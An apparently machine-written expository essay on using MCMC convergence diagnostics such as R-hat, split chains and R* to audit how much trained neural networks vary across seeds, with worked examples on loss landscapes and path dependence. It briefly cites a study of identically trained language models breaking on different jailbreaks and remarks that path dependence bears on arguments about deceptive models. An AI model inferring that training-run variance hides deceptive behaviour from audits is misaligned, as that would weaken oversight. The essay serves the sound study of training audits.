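# MCMC Convergence Diagnostics as a Model for Auditing Neural Network Training

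## Sampling, training and what a representative solution would be

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of algorithms that sample from a probability distribution by taking a random walk that, in the limit, visits each region in proportion to its probability. A finite walk can look finished when it has covered only part of the distribution, so statisticians have developed convergence diagnostics to check for signs of this failure. Developers of neural networks face a related uncertainty, because another training run of the same recipe might have produced a network with the same test score but different behaviour on untested inputs. Convergence diagnostics may help, but how much depends on how closely a training run resembles an MCMC random walk.

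### Sampling with MCMC

In Bayesian statistics the distribution of interest is the posterior. An analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown parameters θ, and updates it on the data D:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The numerator is usually easy to compute for any single θ. The denominator is an integral over every possible θ, and in most realistic problems nobody can compute it. MCMC avoids the integral because it needs only the ratio of the posterior at two points, in which the denominator cancels. In the simplest version, the walk proposes a point θ′ near its current point θ and moves there with probability min(1, π(θ′)/π(θ)), where π is the target distribution, which the analyst wants to sample from. Otherwise it stays at θ for that step. One such walk, from its starting point to its last draw, is called a chain.

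The first draws of a chain reflect its starting point more than the target, so analysts discard them as warmup, or burn-in. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, suggest starting with about half the chain as warmup. They also work through an idealized case, a continuous-time relative of MCMC that moves from one bell curve to another, in which the mean at time t is μ + (μ₀ − μ)e⁻ᵗ. The mean at the start is μ₀, and the mean of the target is μ. The influence of the start shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero, so in practice the analyst wants a bias small enough to ignore. A chain mixes well if it moves readily through the whole target and soon loses the influence of its starting point.

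Mixing is hard when the target has more than one peak. University of Helsinki's *MCMC diagnostics and sampling multimodal distributions* uses the target

π(θ) ∝ exp(−64(θ² − 1)²),

which has two equal peaks, at −1 and +1, and therefore a mean of zero. A chain started at +1 ran for 10,000 steps, with proposed moves of about 0.1. It accepted 47% of its proposals, which is a perfectly healthy rate. After the warmup was gone, the mean of the remaining draws was 0.997. The chain had never crossed. At the midpoint the density is e⁻⁶⁴ times its height at the peaks, or roughly 10⁻²⁸, and a walk with steps of 0.1 has practically no chance of getting through such a gap. Each peak is a mode, meaning a region of high probability that the sampler does not leave in a feasible run.

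An analyst who looked only at those 5,000 draws would see a single peak. This is false convergence, in which every check passes although the draws miss part of the target. One remedy is parallel tempering, which runs extra chains on flattened versions of the target and lets neighbouring chains swap positions. With five chains, the mean in the Helsinki example was −0.08, so both peaks had received close to the correct share of draws.

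A simpler precaution is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them, often with R-hat, a statistic that is near 1 when the chains agree. A second chain started at −1 would have exposed the problem, but one started at +1.1 would have given the same wrong answer as the first. Margossian and Gelman concede that fear of a hidden mode can justify any amount of further computing, since no finite set of chains can rule one out.

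### Training a network

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, mostly called weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the optimizer takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

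w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Most large models use refinements of this rule, but the principle is the same.

The training recipe is everything the developer fixes: data, architecture, optimizer, schedule and stages. A seed is a number that sets the remaining random choices. Language models are trained in at least two stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict text from a very large corpus and produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually with example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers. Most deliberate safety training happens in this stage. Each stage has its own seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), the pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data, while the post-training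 seed sets only the order of the examples. Training twice with the same seed can still produce different networks, because graphics processors can do the same arithmetic in slightly different orders and small discrepancies can grow.

Researchers picture training as movement over a loss landscape, in which every setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. The same landscape can describe sampling. If the loss C(w) is the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood, the posterior is proportional to e^(−C(w)), so a peak of the posterior is a valley of the loss. The Helsinki target corresponds to the loss C(θ) = 64(θ² − 1)², which has valleys at −1 and +1 and a ridge of height 64 between them. Gradient descent with small steps, started almost anywhere in this region, ends at +1 if the starting point is positive and at −1 if it is negative. Both endpoints have zero loss, and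 neither gives any sign that the other exists.

*From Global to Local* (2025) describes real loss landscapes as non-convex with degenerate minima, which means that the low-loss regions consist largely of connected sets of weights that fit the data equally well. This geometry also makes the posterior of a neural network hard to sample by MCMC.

The two procedures share a geometry but have different aims. A chain stuck at +1 has failed because the analyst wanted draws from both peaks, whereas a training run that ends there has succeeded. The analyst keeps thousands of draws from a chain, while the developer typically keeps one endpoint. Adding noise can turn descent into sampling. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) considers a noisy version, Langevin dynamics, whose long-run distribution is proportional to e^(−C/T), which is exactly the posterior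 at temperature T = 1. Ordinary training is not guaranteed to sample from the posterior.

### What one network can reveal about a recipe

A safety test usually examines one finished network, but readers tend to treat the result as information about how the developer trained it. Chang and colleagues point out that studies of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's refusals) evaluate a single saved network but attribute its weaknesses to its pretraining data and safety training. That attribution holds only if running the same training recipe again would produce a network with much the same weaknesses. The audit question is how much an evaluator can infer about the recipe from one network.

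A single training run sometimes reveals little about what its recipe usually produces. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports on a 151-million-parameter Turkish language model whose released recipe was trained with three seeds on identical data. The three networks failed 3, 9 and 18 times on a 50-trial behaviour test called the identity gate. An evaluator with only one of them would have put the failure rate at 6%, 18% or 36%, depending on the seed. If all three had shared a true rate of 20%, independent trials would typically have moved each count by about three, so chance in the test itself is unlikely to explain the whole range. For a later recipe, helpfulness scores ran from 75.2 to 81.2 across three seeds, nearly as wide a span as the developers had seen over their last fourteen checkpoints from all recipes, and they stopped interpreting one-point differences. This model was very small, and the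 spread may be smaller in larger ones.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that when many comparisons conclude recipe B is worse because recipe A scored higher, they assume that a second run of A would score about the same. The project tested this assumption by changing only the fine-tuning seed, which set part of the initial weights and the order of the data. The variance between training runs was roughly twice the benchmark's sampling variance, which is the error that papers more often report.

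### Three populations

A network is representative if its behaviour is typical of some population of networks, and that population has to be named. At least three such populations are in use.

A Bayesian would choose the **posterior** as the population, with networks weighted by their prior plausibility and how well they fit the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines a version of the posterior over functions instead of weights, where a function f is identified with the labels a network gives to a fixed set of test inputs. P_B(f | S) is then the probability of getting f by drawing weights at random from the prior and keeping only draws that fit the training set S without error. Working with functions suits an audit because it is the outputs that matter, not the individual weights. Margossian and Gelman likewise advise summarizing the predictions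 of Bayesian neural networks.

The **seed population** is the set of networks that the same recipe would produce under other seeds. Mingard and colleagues write P_OPT(f | S) for the probability that an optimizer, started from random weights, reaches the function f with zero training error. They estimated it by training between 10,000 and a million small networks per experiment and counting how often each function appeared. P_OPT correlated strongly with the Bayesian posterior probability of f, though smaller differences remained, depending on settings such as batch size.

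The measured spread among trained networks depends on which random choices vary. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks. In each pool they varied only the initial weights, only the data order, only the dropout pattern (which units are randomly switched off during training), or all three. On three tabular datasets, varying the initial weights generally gave the widest spread of accuracies, and varying all three gave a similar spread. Someone who reshuffled the data but kept the same initial weights would have underestimated how much the recipe's networks differ.

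**The equal-fit population.** This contains every network that fits the data about as well as the best one, whether or not any training procedure would find it. Its usual name is the Rashomon set. For a tolerance ε,

R_ε = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε },

where L* is the lowest loss any network of that architecture achieves, measured by Apicella and colleagues on held-out data. Nobody can list this set for a neural network. What they computed is an "empirical" Rashomon set, the members of a trained pool that came within ε of the pool's best. That is a filtered sample of the seed population, and it omits every good network that training does not reach.

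A made-up example shows how the three differ. Suppose a network has a single weight w between 0 and 10. The loss is zero on two flat valley floors, A from 2.0 to 2.1 and B from 8.5 to 9.4, with a ridge between them at 8. Training starts at a uniformly random point and goes downhill, so the 80% of starts below the ridge end in A. But A holds only a tenth of the zero-loss settings, because its floor is 0.1 wide and B's is 0.9. If the prior favours small weights and is nine times as dense on A as on B, it offsets the difference in width, and the posterior gives the two valleys equal probability.

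| Population | Share in valley A | What determines the share |
|---|---|---|
| Seed population | 80% | where runs start and how they descend |
| Posterior | 50% | width of the floor, weighted by the prior |
| Equal-fit population | 10% | width of the floor alone |

This recipe usually produces a network from valley A, even though such networks are rare among the settings that fit. The valley floors differ in size by a factor of nine with one weight, and the difference becomes enormous with many. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that a valley twice as flat along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume.

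Small real networks show the same split. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) collected 2,000 networks trained with SGD and 2,000 found by drawing weights at random until a draw fit. All of them classified 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 perfectly. The SGD networks averaged 96.3% on test images and the randomly drawn networks 82.8%. A network with 96% accuracy was therefore typical of the recipe but unusual among perfect fits. With the flat prior used here and a likelihood that depends only on whether the fit is perfect, the posterior is the same as the equal-fit population. The recipe's details also mattered. With a poorly scaled initialization, SGD averaged only 83.6%, almost the same as random drawing, because the optimizer in effect stopped early.

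Sixteen images is an extreme case. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) used a specialized random walk to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, in networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit the training data perfectly was 28.5%, against 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap fell by more than half, and it also shrank as the data grew in most of the paper's other comparisons. However, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, for a simplified class of networks, that typical fitting weights do not generalize well when width is large compared with depth. The size of the gap in a modern language model is unknown, since such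 a model is very different from a network with binary weights trained on 600 images.

For most audits, the seed population is the right reference, because training recipes produce the networks that people deploy. The posterior is better for someone who wants calibrated Bayesian predictions. The equal-fit population matters when a developer might change the optimizer but keep the data, since the new optimizer could reach networks that the old one never did.

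### Path dependence

Alignment researchers call part of this problem "path dependence", the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on exactly how its training was set up and unfolded (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*). When path dependence is highest, the circuits (working parts) that a network acquires early vary from run to run, survive to the end of training and shape the final behaviour. When it is lowest, repeated runs and similar setups reach the same outcome whatever the order of learning, and late training often replaces early circuits altogether. Low path dependence resembles a chain that mixes well. Hebbar and Hubinger take no firm position on which extreme is closer to the truth.

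If path dependence is high, a check halfway through training is good evidence about the finished model, and an early intervention can have lasting effects, but two laboratories using nearly the same procedure may get different results. The degree of path dependence also affects arguments about whether training would produce deceptive models.

Hebbar and Hubinger break the idea into parts that could vary separately. One is variance across runs, which is how much the final models differ if only the seed changes. Another is sensitivity to small changes in the setup, such as differences in implementation between two laboratories that follow the same general approach. They guess that the parts are correlated but say they have no proof.

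The comments on the post give a good reason to keep these two apart. One reader offered to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because training results replicate so well. Another replied that replication does not rule out path dependence. Suppose all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts lead to the same outcome. Random sampling would almost never find the exception, but a deliberate nudge needs only about 50 bits of selection (2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵), and simple changes to training can supply that. In the commenter's example, a toy network two layers deep and 500 units wide had about 100 initial steps with a penalty on large weights, followed by ordinary training. Its decision boundary differed from the one produced by ordinary training alone, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 further steps.

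The reply was that both sides had the same model of training and disagreed about the term, because "path dependence" seemed the wrong name if the path makes no difference across the runs that the procedure actually generates. For an audit, the substance matters more than the label. Repeating a recipe with new seeds measures variance across runs. If all the networks agree, the auditor has learned something about that recipe as written, but very little about the same recipe with a slightly different first hour of training, because small deliberate changes can alter the result even when changing the seed does not.

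In the comments on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Robert Kirk questioned whether machine learning as a whole has either high or low path dependence. He argued that some training processes are clearly path-dependent, and that low path dependence is much harder to establish because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on essentially all inputs. He preferred to treat path dependence as a property of a particular training process, which a developer might then choose to raise or lower, and Hubinger agreed.

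## How statisticians compare several chains

Comparing several chains is an older statistical counterpart to repeating a training recipe with new seeds. Statisticians usually do this with R-hat, which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin devised in 1990 after a misleading simulation.

The simulation used the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each site of a lattice points up or down and neighbours tend to align. Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler Provides a False Sense of Security*, ran it on a 100 × 100 lattice and recorded how strongly neighbouring sites agreed. In theory, this correlation should be near 0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. A chain that started from random sites seemed to level off after the first thousand of its 2,000 steps. Another chain, which started with every site aligned, also levelled off, but at a higher value. Neither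 chain on its own showed any sign that it had not converged. The distribution of the correlation has a single peak, so the chains differed because they moved slowly, not because a gap separated them as in the Helsinki example.

Gelman's (2012) *The first version of my inference from iterative simulation using parallel sequences* reprints the note that proposed a remedy and traces the idea of comparing chains to a 1959 physics paper by L. D. Fosdick. Fosdick stopped simulating once different groups of chains agreed to within a preset tolerance. Gelman and Rubin instead compared the differences between chains with the variation within each chain, so nobody had to choose a tolerance in the units of the problem.

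### Building R-hat

R-hat applies to one number at a time, such as a single parameter or a single prediction. Suppose that M chains have each produced N draws after warmup. Let θ̄ₘ be the mean of chain m, θ̄ the mean of all the draws together, and sₘ² the variance of the draws inside chain m. The within-chain variance W is the average of the separate variances:

W = (1/M) Σ sₘ²

The between-chain variance B measures how far apart the chain means lie:

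B = N/(M − 1) × Σ (θ̄ₘ − θ̄)²

The factor N puts B on the same scale as W. The mean of N independent draws from the target has variance σ²/N, where σ² is the target's variance, so multiplying by N gives σ². If every draw were independent and came from the target, B and W would both estimate σ².

MCMC draws are usually correlated, and W then comes out too small. Vats and Knudson (2018), in *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, give its expected value for a chain that already samples from the target:

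E(s²) = N/(N − 1) × (σ² − Var(θ̄ₘ))

A slow chain covers only part of the target in N steps, and which part it covers differs from chain to chain. That variation appears in the chain means and is missing from the variance inside each chain. But B/N is an estimate of exactly this missing piece, Var(θ̄ₘ). Adding it back gives the pooled estimate V of the target's variance, and R-hat is the square root of the ratio of V to W:

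V = (N − 1)/N × W + B/N

R-hat = √(V/W)

As the chains grow longer, B/N shrinks towards zero, W rises towards σ², and R-hat falls to 1.

Take a target with two equal peaks at −1 and +1, as in the Helsinki example but with broader peaks. Four chains of 1,000 draws have means −1, −1, 1 and 1, and each has a variance of 0.25. The overall mean is 0, so

B = (1000/3) × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 1,333

V = 0.999 × 0.25 + 1.333 ≈ 1.58

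R-hat = √(1.58/0.25) ≈ 2.5

The true variance of this target is 1.25, the sum of 0.25 from the width of the peaks and 1 from their distance from zero. W is far below this value, and V is somewhat above it.

Suppose that all four chains had started at the right-hand peak. Their means would all be close to 1, B/N would be close to zero, V would equal W, and R-hat would be 1. The formula uses only the draws, and none of them comes from the left-hand peak. If each chain is equally likely to start at either peak, all four will start at the same peak one time in eight.

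### Starting points and split chains

Gelman and Rubin ask for starting points more widely spread than the target distribution. V, the variance estimated from all the chains together, then starts too large, while W, the average variance within each chain, starts too small. R-hat falls toward 1 as both approach the true variance. If the starting points are close together, V is also too small, and R-hat can reach 1 while both estimates are wrong.

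Brooks and Gelman's *General Methods for Monitoring Convergence of Iterative Simulations* (1998) describes an example with five chains, using data on survival times in four groups of mice. For the parameter that sets the shape of the survival curve, R-hat dropped quickly below 1.1 between steps 800 and 1,300. An analyst who stopped at step 1,000 would have reported a 90% interval that contained only 79.8% of the target distribution. At step 1,300 one chain entered a region that none of the five had visited, and by step 2,500 the others had explored it too. Brooks and Gelman attribute the problem to starting points that were not spread widely enough. Both V and W were still rising when their ratio appeared stable, so they advise plotting the two separately and waiting until each has levelled off.

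R-hat can dip in this way even when the starting points are widely spread. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues explain in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) that the early part of a simulation may pull all the chains towards the centre of the distribution before they spread out again. The between-chain variance then falls before it rises, and a check made at the low point passes before the chains have converged.

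Choosing widely spread starting points requires some knowledge of the target distribution. Gelman and Rubin proposed running an optimizer from many places to locate the modes, then scattering chains around them. Margossian and Gelman suggest drawing starting points from the prior, which is usually broader than the posterior. Changing a training seed differs from both methods because it only draws new initial weights from the same distribution, which the recipe fixes. To spread the starting points more widely, an auditor would have to change that distribution, and the resulting networks would no longer belong to the recipe's seed population.

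Analysts also cut each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains. If four chains all drift steadily from −1 to +1, their means agree and R-hat is 1, even though none has settled. After the cut, the first halves have a mean of −0.5 and the second halves a mean of +0.5. If the drift is smooth, the variance within each half is only about 0.08, so R-hat rises to about 2.1.

### Faults that leave the means alone

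Because B depends only on chain means, R-hat in this form cannot detect a chain that has the correct mean but the wrong variance. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains of 1,000 draws, one of which had a third of the variance of the others, as if it had never reached the tails of the target. R-hat stayed well below 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions of the simulation. With variances of 1, 1, 1 and 1/3 and equal means, W is 0.83 and B/N is almost zero, so R-hat is about 1.

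Another test used four chains of draws from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. One chain was shifted two units to the right, which is twice the distribution's scale. R-hat was again very close to 1, because a few enormous draws dominate W, the within-chain variance, and a shift of two units is negligible beside them.

Their remedy for heavy tails is rank-normalization. The analyst pools all S draws, replaces each by its rank r, and converts the rank to the value expected at that position in a standard normal distribution:

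z = Φ⁻¹((r − 3/8)/(S + 1/4))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The largest of 4,000 draws gets a score of about 3.6, whether its original value was 10 or 10 million. The analyst then computes R-hat on the scores. Extreme draws no longer inflate W, and a chain that sits too far to the right shows up because it holds too many high ranks.

To detect differences in spread, folding replaces each draw with its distance from the median of all the draws, |θ − median(θ)|. A chain that is too narrow has distances that are too small on average, so a difference in spread becomes a difference in means, which R-hat can detect. Vehtari and colleagues compute the rank-normalized statistic on both the original and the folded draws and report the larger value.

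They also lowered the threshold from 1.1 to 1.01. Gelman and Rubin had read R-hat as the factor by which the uncertainty in an estimate might still shrink if the chains ran forever, and on that reading 1.1 leaves little to gain. The dip described above undermines this reading. Vats and Knudson showed that 1.1 is also lax on its own terms. They ran three short chains on a simple bell-shaped target, kept 75 draws from each, and got an R-hat of 1.005 although the estimated curve was far from the true one. They derive the approximation

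R-hat ≈ √(1 + M/ESS)

where ESS, the effective sample size, is the number of independent draws that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. A value of 1.1 corresponds to about five independent draws per chain, and 1.01 to about 50. Of 100 papers from 2017 that they sampled, 43 used 1.1 and ten used something looser.

Vehtari and colleagues measured how large a fault has to be before four chains exceed each threshold:

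| Fault | Found at 1.1 | Found at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Same trend in all chains | trend makes up 30% of the variance | trend makes up 2% of the variance |
| One chain shifted | by 1 standard deviation | by 1/3 of a standard deviation |
| One chain too narrow (folded draws) | standard deviation under 1/4 of the others' | standard deviation under 3/4 of the others' |

### One long chain or several

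In 1992 the journal *Statistical Science* printed two papers back to back that gave opposite advice on whether to run several chains. Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences*, recommended several independent chains, and wrote for researchers who care more about their data than about the probability theory of simulation. Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, argued for one long run. Geyer held that a single run is sufficient if it is long enough, and that adding more runs does not make a conclusion valid when the runs are too short.

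Geyer accepted that disagreement between chains proves they are too short, but argued that agreement should not reassure anyone. His example was the "witch's hat", a distribution with a wide flat brim and a tall narrow peak. The Gibbs sampler, which updates one coordinate at a time, can step from the brim to the peak only when all the other coordinates already line up with it. The chance of this falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. Many short chains can all miss the peak, even with evenly scattered starting points, and they will then agree with one another.

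Gelman and Rubin's method discards more of the computation. It drops the first half of every chain, whereas Geyer thought dropping the first 1 or 2% of one long run was usually enough. Geyer also objected to using an optimizer to find the starting points, because a search from many places can miss modes just as a set of chains can. This objection matters for neural networks, where the "chains" are themselves optimizer runs.

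Geyer's paper also contains awkward evidence against the single run. To check an example from Gelman and Rubin, Geyer had run a chain for a million steps and seen no sign of a problem. In a note added in proof, Geyer reports that the simulation had used the wrong prior. That prior gives a posterior with infinite total mass, so the chain had no distribution to converge to. Throughout the run, it had moved around a region that looked like the right answer. A chain that started with one variance at 10⁻⁶ collapsed towards zero and would have revealed the mistake. However, Geyer points out that the collapse happened only from starting values much lower than any the correct posterior would produce, so an ordinary set of scattered starts might have missed it too.

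Vehtari and colleagues report a failure of the kind that worried Geyer. They ran four chains of 400,000 steps on a small model of coaching effects in eight schools, discarded the first half, and kept every 200th draw of the rest. R-hat did not detect a problem, yet the estimated mean was more than three standard deviations from the value they got after rewriting the same model in a form that is easier to sample. All four chains had failed in the same narrow part of the posterior. Plots of each chain's ranks and checks specific to the sampler did reveal the fault.

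Gelman returned to the dispute in a blog post, *A centipede many times over*, and attributed much of it to the different kinds of work he and Geyer did. Geyer dealt with large discrete models in genetics, where a chain can get stuck somewhere absurd and each problem needs its own program. Gelman fitted smaller continuous models in social science and wanted a check that works routinely. The two hardly differ on the logic, since Gelman also says that a failure to mix is a sure sign of a problem but that chains can mix without having converged.

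Statisticians disagree about how many chains to run. Vehtari and colleagues advise at least four, while a textbook chapter, *Convergence diagnostics*, mostly follows Geyer and uses one. Vats and Knudson offer a version of R-hat for a single chain, which estimates the variance of the chain's mean from the averages of successive blocks of draws. This estimate is much less noisy than B, but the block averages also agree when a chain never leaves one peak. Cowles, Roberts and Rosenthal (1997) combine the two approaches. They warn that some ways of using diagnostics can bias the final estimate, and recommend using pilot chains to choose the warmup length and a separate long chain to draw conclusions.

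An auditor of neural networks can't really follow Geyer and rely on one long run. One long chain is enough only if it would eventually visit the whole target distribution, and a training run would not. The auditor therefore has to compare separate runs. If two seeds behave differently, the recipe's outcome varies, but a handful of seeds behaving alike is much weaker evidence that the outcome is stable. Both sides agree that the same limit applies to comparing chains.

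### R*: predicting which chain a draw came from

Even the improved R-hat examines one quantity at a time, so it can miss a fault in how quantities vary together. Lambert and Vehtari (2020), in *R**, start from the idea that if chains have mixed, nobody should be able to tell from a draw which chain produced it. They label every draw with its chain, train a classifier on 70% of the draws, and test it on the other 30%. The classifier is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data. With N chains, guessing at random is right 1/N of the time, and the statistic is the ratio of the classifier's accuracy to that figure:

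R* = accuracy/(1/N) = N × accuracy

With four chains, an accuracy of 25% gives R* = 1 and an accuracy of 30% gives 1.2.

One test of R* used four chains of 2,000 draws of two variables. In three chains the variables were unrelated, and in the fourth they had a correlation of 0.9. Each variable alone had the same distribution in every chain. R-hat was below 1.001 for both variables, a clear pass. The average R* was 1.14, and more than 99% of the values in its uncertainty distribution were above 1.

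An example with 50 heavy-tailed Cauchy variables shows a benefit and a drawback of R*. In a form of the model that is hard to sample, every R-hat had fallen below 1.01 after about 10,400 steps, although the estimates of extreme values were still poor. R* was still above 2 after 25,000 steps. But for an easier form of the same model, R* was about 1.05 after 25,000 steps, even though the estimates had been good since about step 10,000. Given enough draws, a classifier can detect differences too small to matter. R* also depends on how the data are randomly split. In 100 repeated calculations on one set of short, unmixed chains, four gave a value below 1.

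Lambert and Vehtari found that R-hat and R* become less sensitive to a single differing chain as more chains are added. They used sets of 2 to 32 chains in which one chain had a third of the standard deviation of the others, which all had the same distribution. With 16 or more chains, the median R-hat was below 1.01. R* also fell, though never below 1.10. R-hat also becomes less sensitive to a chain with the wrong mean. If one chain out of M has a mean one standard deviation away from the rest, R-hat is about √(1 + 1/M), which is 1.12 for four chains and just under 1.01 for fifty. This is a serious weakness for an audit, because the one run in fifty that behaves differently may be the one the auditor most needs to find. A single overall statistic is less likely to flag such a run in a larger set, even though a larger set is more likely to contain one.

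### The missing within-run variance

All these statistics need many draws from each chain, but a training run normally produces only one final network. With N = 1, the sample variance within a run is zero divided by zero, so W and R-hat are undefined. R* also fails because its classifier needs separate examples from each run for training and testing.

The auditor can still measure the spread between runs but has no within-chain variance, W, against which to judge it. Margossian and Gelman show that requiring R-hat to be at most 1 + ε means requiring the variance of the chain means to be no more than about 2εW. At the 1.01 threshold, the standard deviation of the chain means can be at most about 0.14 times the standard deviation within a chain. Without W, the auditor has to decide in advance how much disagreement is acceptable, as Fosdick did.

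Using test questions as extra draws gives the wrong scale. The three seeds of the small Turkish model failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials. If each trial counts as a draw worth 0 or 1, W is 0.148, the variance of the three failure rates is 0.023, and R-hat is about 1.07. The runs would pass the old threshold even though one network fails six times as often as another. This is because W here measures how unpredictable a single trial is, which is large for any network that sometimes fails. Comparing B with W directly is more informative. The two would be about equal if the three networks had the same failure rate, but B is nearly eight times W.

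Other stand-ins for W would need several networks from each run. Late checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save near the end of training, require no extra training. But their spread depends heavily on the learning rate, which most schedules reduce towards zero. If final accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs and 0.5 points between the late checkpoints of one run, R-hat is about 4. If a lower learning rate cuts the standard deviation between checkpoints to 0.05 points, R-hat rises to about 40, even though the variation between runs has not changed.

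For language models, a cleaner design is to train several base models and post-train each one several times with different seeds. W is then the variance among assistants that share a base model, and R-hat is roughly √(1 + b/w), where b is the variance that the choice of base model adds and w is the variance that post-training adds. A value of 1.41 would mean that the two stages contribute equally. This ratio measures where the variation comes from, but not whether any run has explored enough. The 1.01 threshold would make little sense with so few networks. In an influenza model from Margossian and Gelman, five repeats with only 40 draws each gave R-hat values from 0.95 to 1.22, even though the chains were already close to their target. The design is also expensive because it requires several pretraining runs.

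An auditor could also start a short random walk through nearby weights from each finished network, and use the variation in behaviour along the walk as W. This is the closest match to the original statistic, since each training run would then supply a real chain. But the auditor has to choose the walk's temperature and length, and a hotter or longer walk gives a larger W and a smaller R-hat for the same networks. Margossian and Gelman describe nested R-hat, a variant for very short chains that compares groups of chains with a shared starting point, but it needs more than one chain from each start.

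## What distribution a trained network is drawn from

Every statistic in the previous section assumes a target distribution, which the analyst chooses before running any chains. A developer training a network specifies a loss and a training recipe instead. The recipe may not give the weights a long-run distribution, and if it does, the developer did not choose that distribution.

### Gradient descent in a single valley

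The simplest case has one weight w and a quadratic loss, L(w) = ½aw², where the curvature a measures how steeply the valley walls rise. The exact gradient is aw. Because the optimizer sees only a small batch of examples, it works with aw + ξ, where ξ is a random error with mean zero and variance s. With step size h (the learning rate), each update is

w_{t+1} = w_t − h(aw_t + ξ_t) = (1 − ha)w_t − hξ_t

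The update shrinks the old position by a factor of 1 − ha and adds fresh noise. The noise is independent of the old position, so the variances add:

v_{t+1} = (1 − ha)²v_t + h²s

The variance stops changing when v_{t+1} = v_t, which gives

v = h²s/(1 − (1 − ha)²) = hs/(a(2 − ha))

For h = 0.1, a = 1 and s = 1, the variance is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053, so the weight keeps fluctuating around the minimum with a standard deviation of about 0.23.

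*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives the same result for many weights, with matrices in place of a and s. Earlier work treated training as a continuous process, which gives the simpler formula hs/(2a). The two formulas agree only for small steps, and once h exceeds 2/a the weight diverges.

| Step size h (a = 1, s = 1) | Exact variance | Small-step formula | Steps to halve the influence of the start |
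|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 19 | 0.95 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 693 |

With a constant step size, gradient descent is a Markov chain with a long-run distribution. An auditor could run several chains and use R-hat to check whether they have reached the same distribution. But that distribution depends on the learning rate and, through s, on the batch size. Doubling the batch size halves s and so halves the variance, even though the data and the model have not changed.

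Most recipes lower the learning rate towards zero, and the variance then goes to zero as well. The network stops moving because its steps have become tiny, wherever it is and even if it has not sampled from any distribution. If all runs ended in the same quadratic valley, they would stop at the same point, but the posterior for that valley would still have some width.

Nearly flat directions differ because training may end while the weights still depend on where they started. With a curvature of 0.001 and h = 0.1, 1,000 steps leave (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 90%, of the initial offset. A chain in this state would still be in its warmup. Large networks have many directions that hardly affect the loss, and along these the trained weights may remain close to the initial values set by the seed.

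*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes the general difficulty as a question of which of two limits is taken first. If the noise goes to zero before the run time goes to infinity, the weights follow the slope down from their starting point and stay in whatever valley they reach. If the run time goes to infinity first, with some noise left, the weights eventually cross every ridge, and reducing the noise afterwards gives the low-noise posterior. Suppose the valley at −1 in the Helsinki landscape were slightly deeper than the one at +1. Every run with a positive start would still finish at +1 if the noise went to zero first, but nearly all the probability would end up at −1 if the run time went to infinity first.

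### Evidence that training resembles Bayesian sampling

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposed to use the jitter of constant-step descent as a cheap sampler. The idea is to choose the learning rate so that the long-run distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. With one weight the calculation is short. If L is the average loss over N examples and the prior is flat, the posterior is proportional to e^(−NL(w)), which is a bell curve with variance 1/(Na). Setting this equal to hs/(2a) gives

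h = 2/(Ns)

With 1,000 examples and s = 1, the right learning rate is 0.002. At 0.1, the weight's variance would be about 53 times the posterior variance.

With many weights, a single learning rate usually cannot match the posterior's variance in every direction. A direction with 100 times the curvature of another has a hundredth of its posterior variance. Near a minimum, however, the noise from small batches is roughly proportional to the curvature, so the curvature a cancels out of hs/(2a) and descent spreads about equally far in both directions. Liu and colleagues call this proportionality somewhat crude. Mandt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a full matrix of step sizes matched to the noise would recover the exact posterior. Such a matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so it is impractical for a large network.

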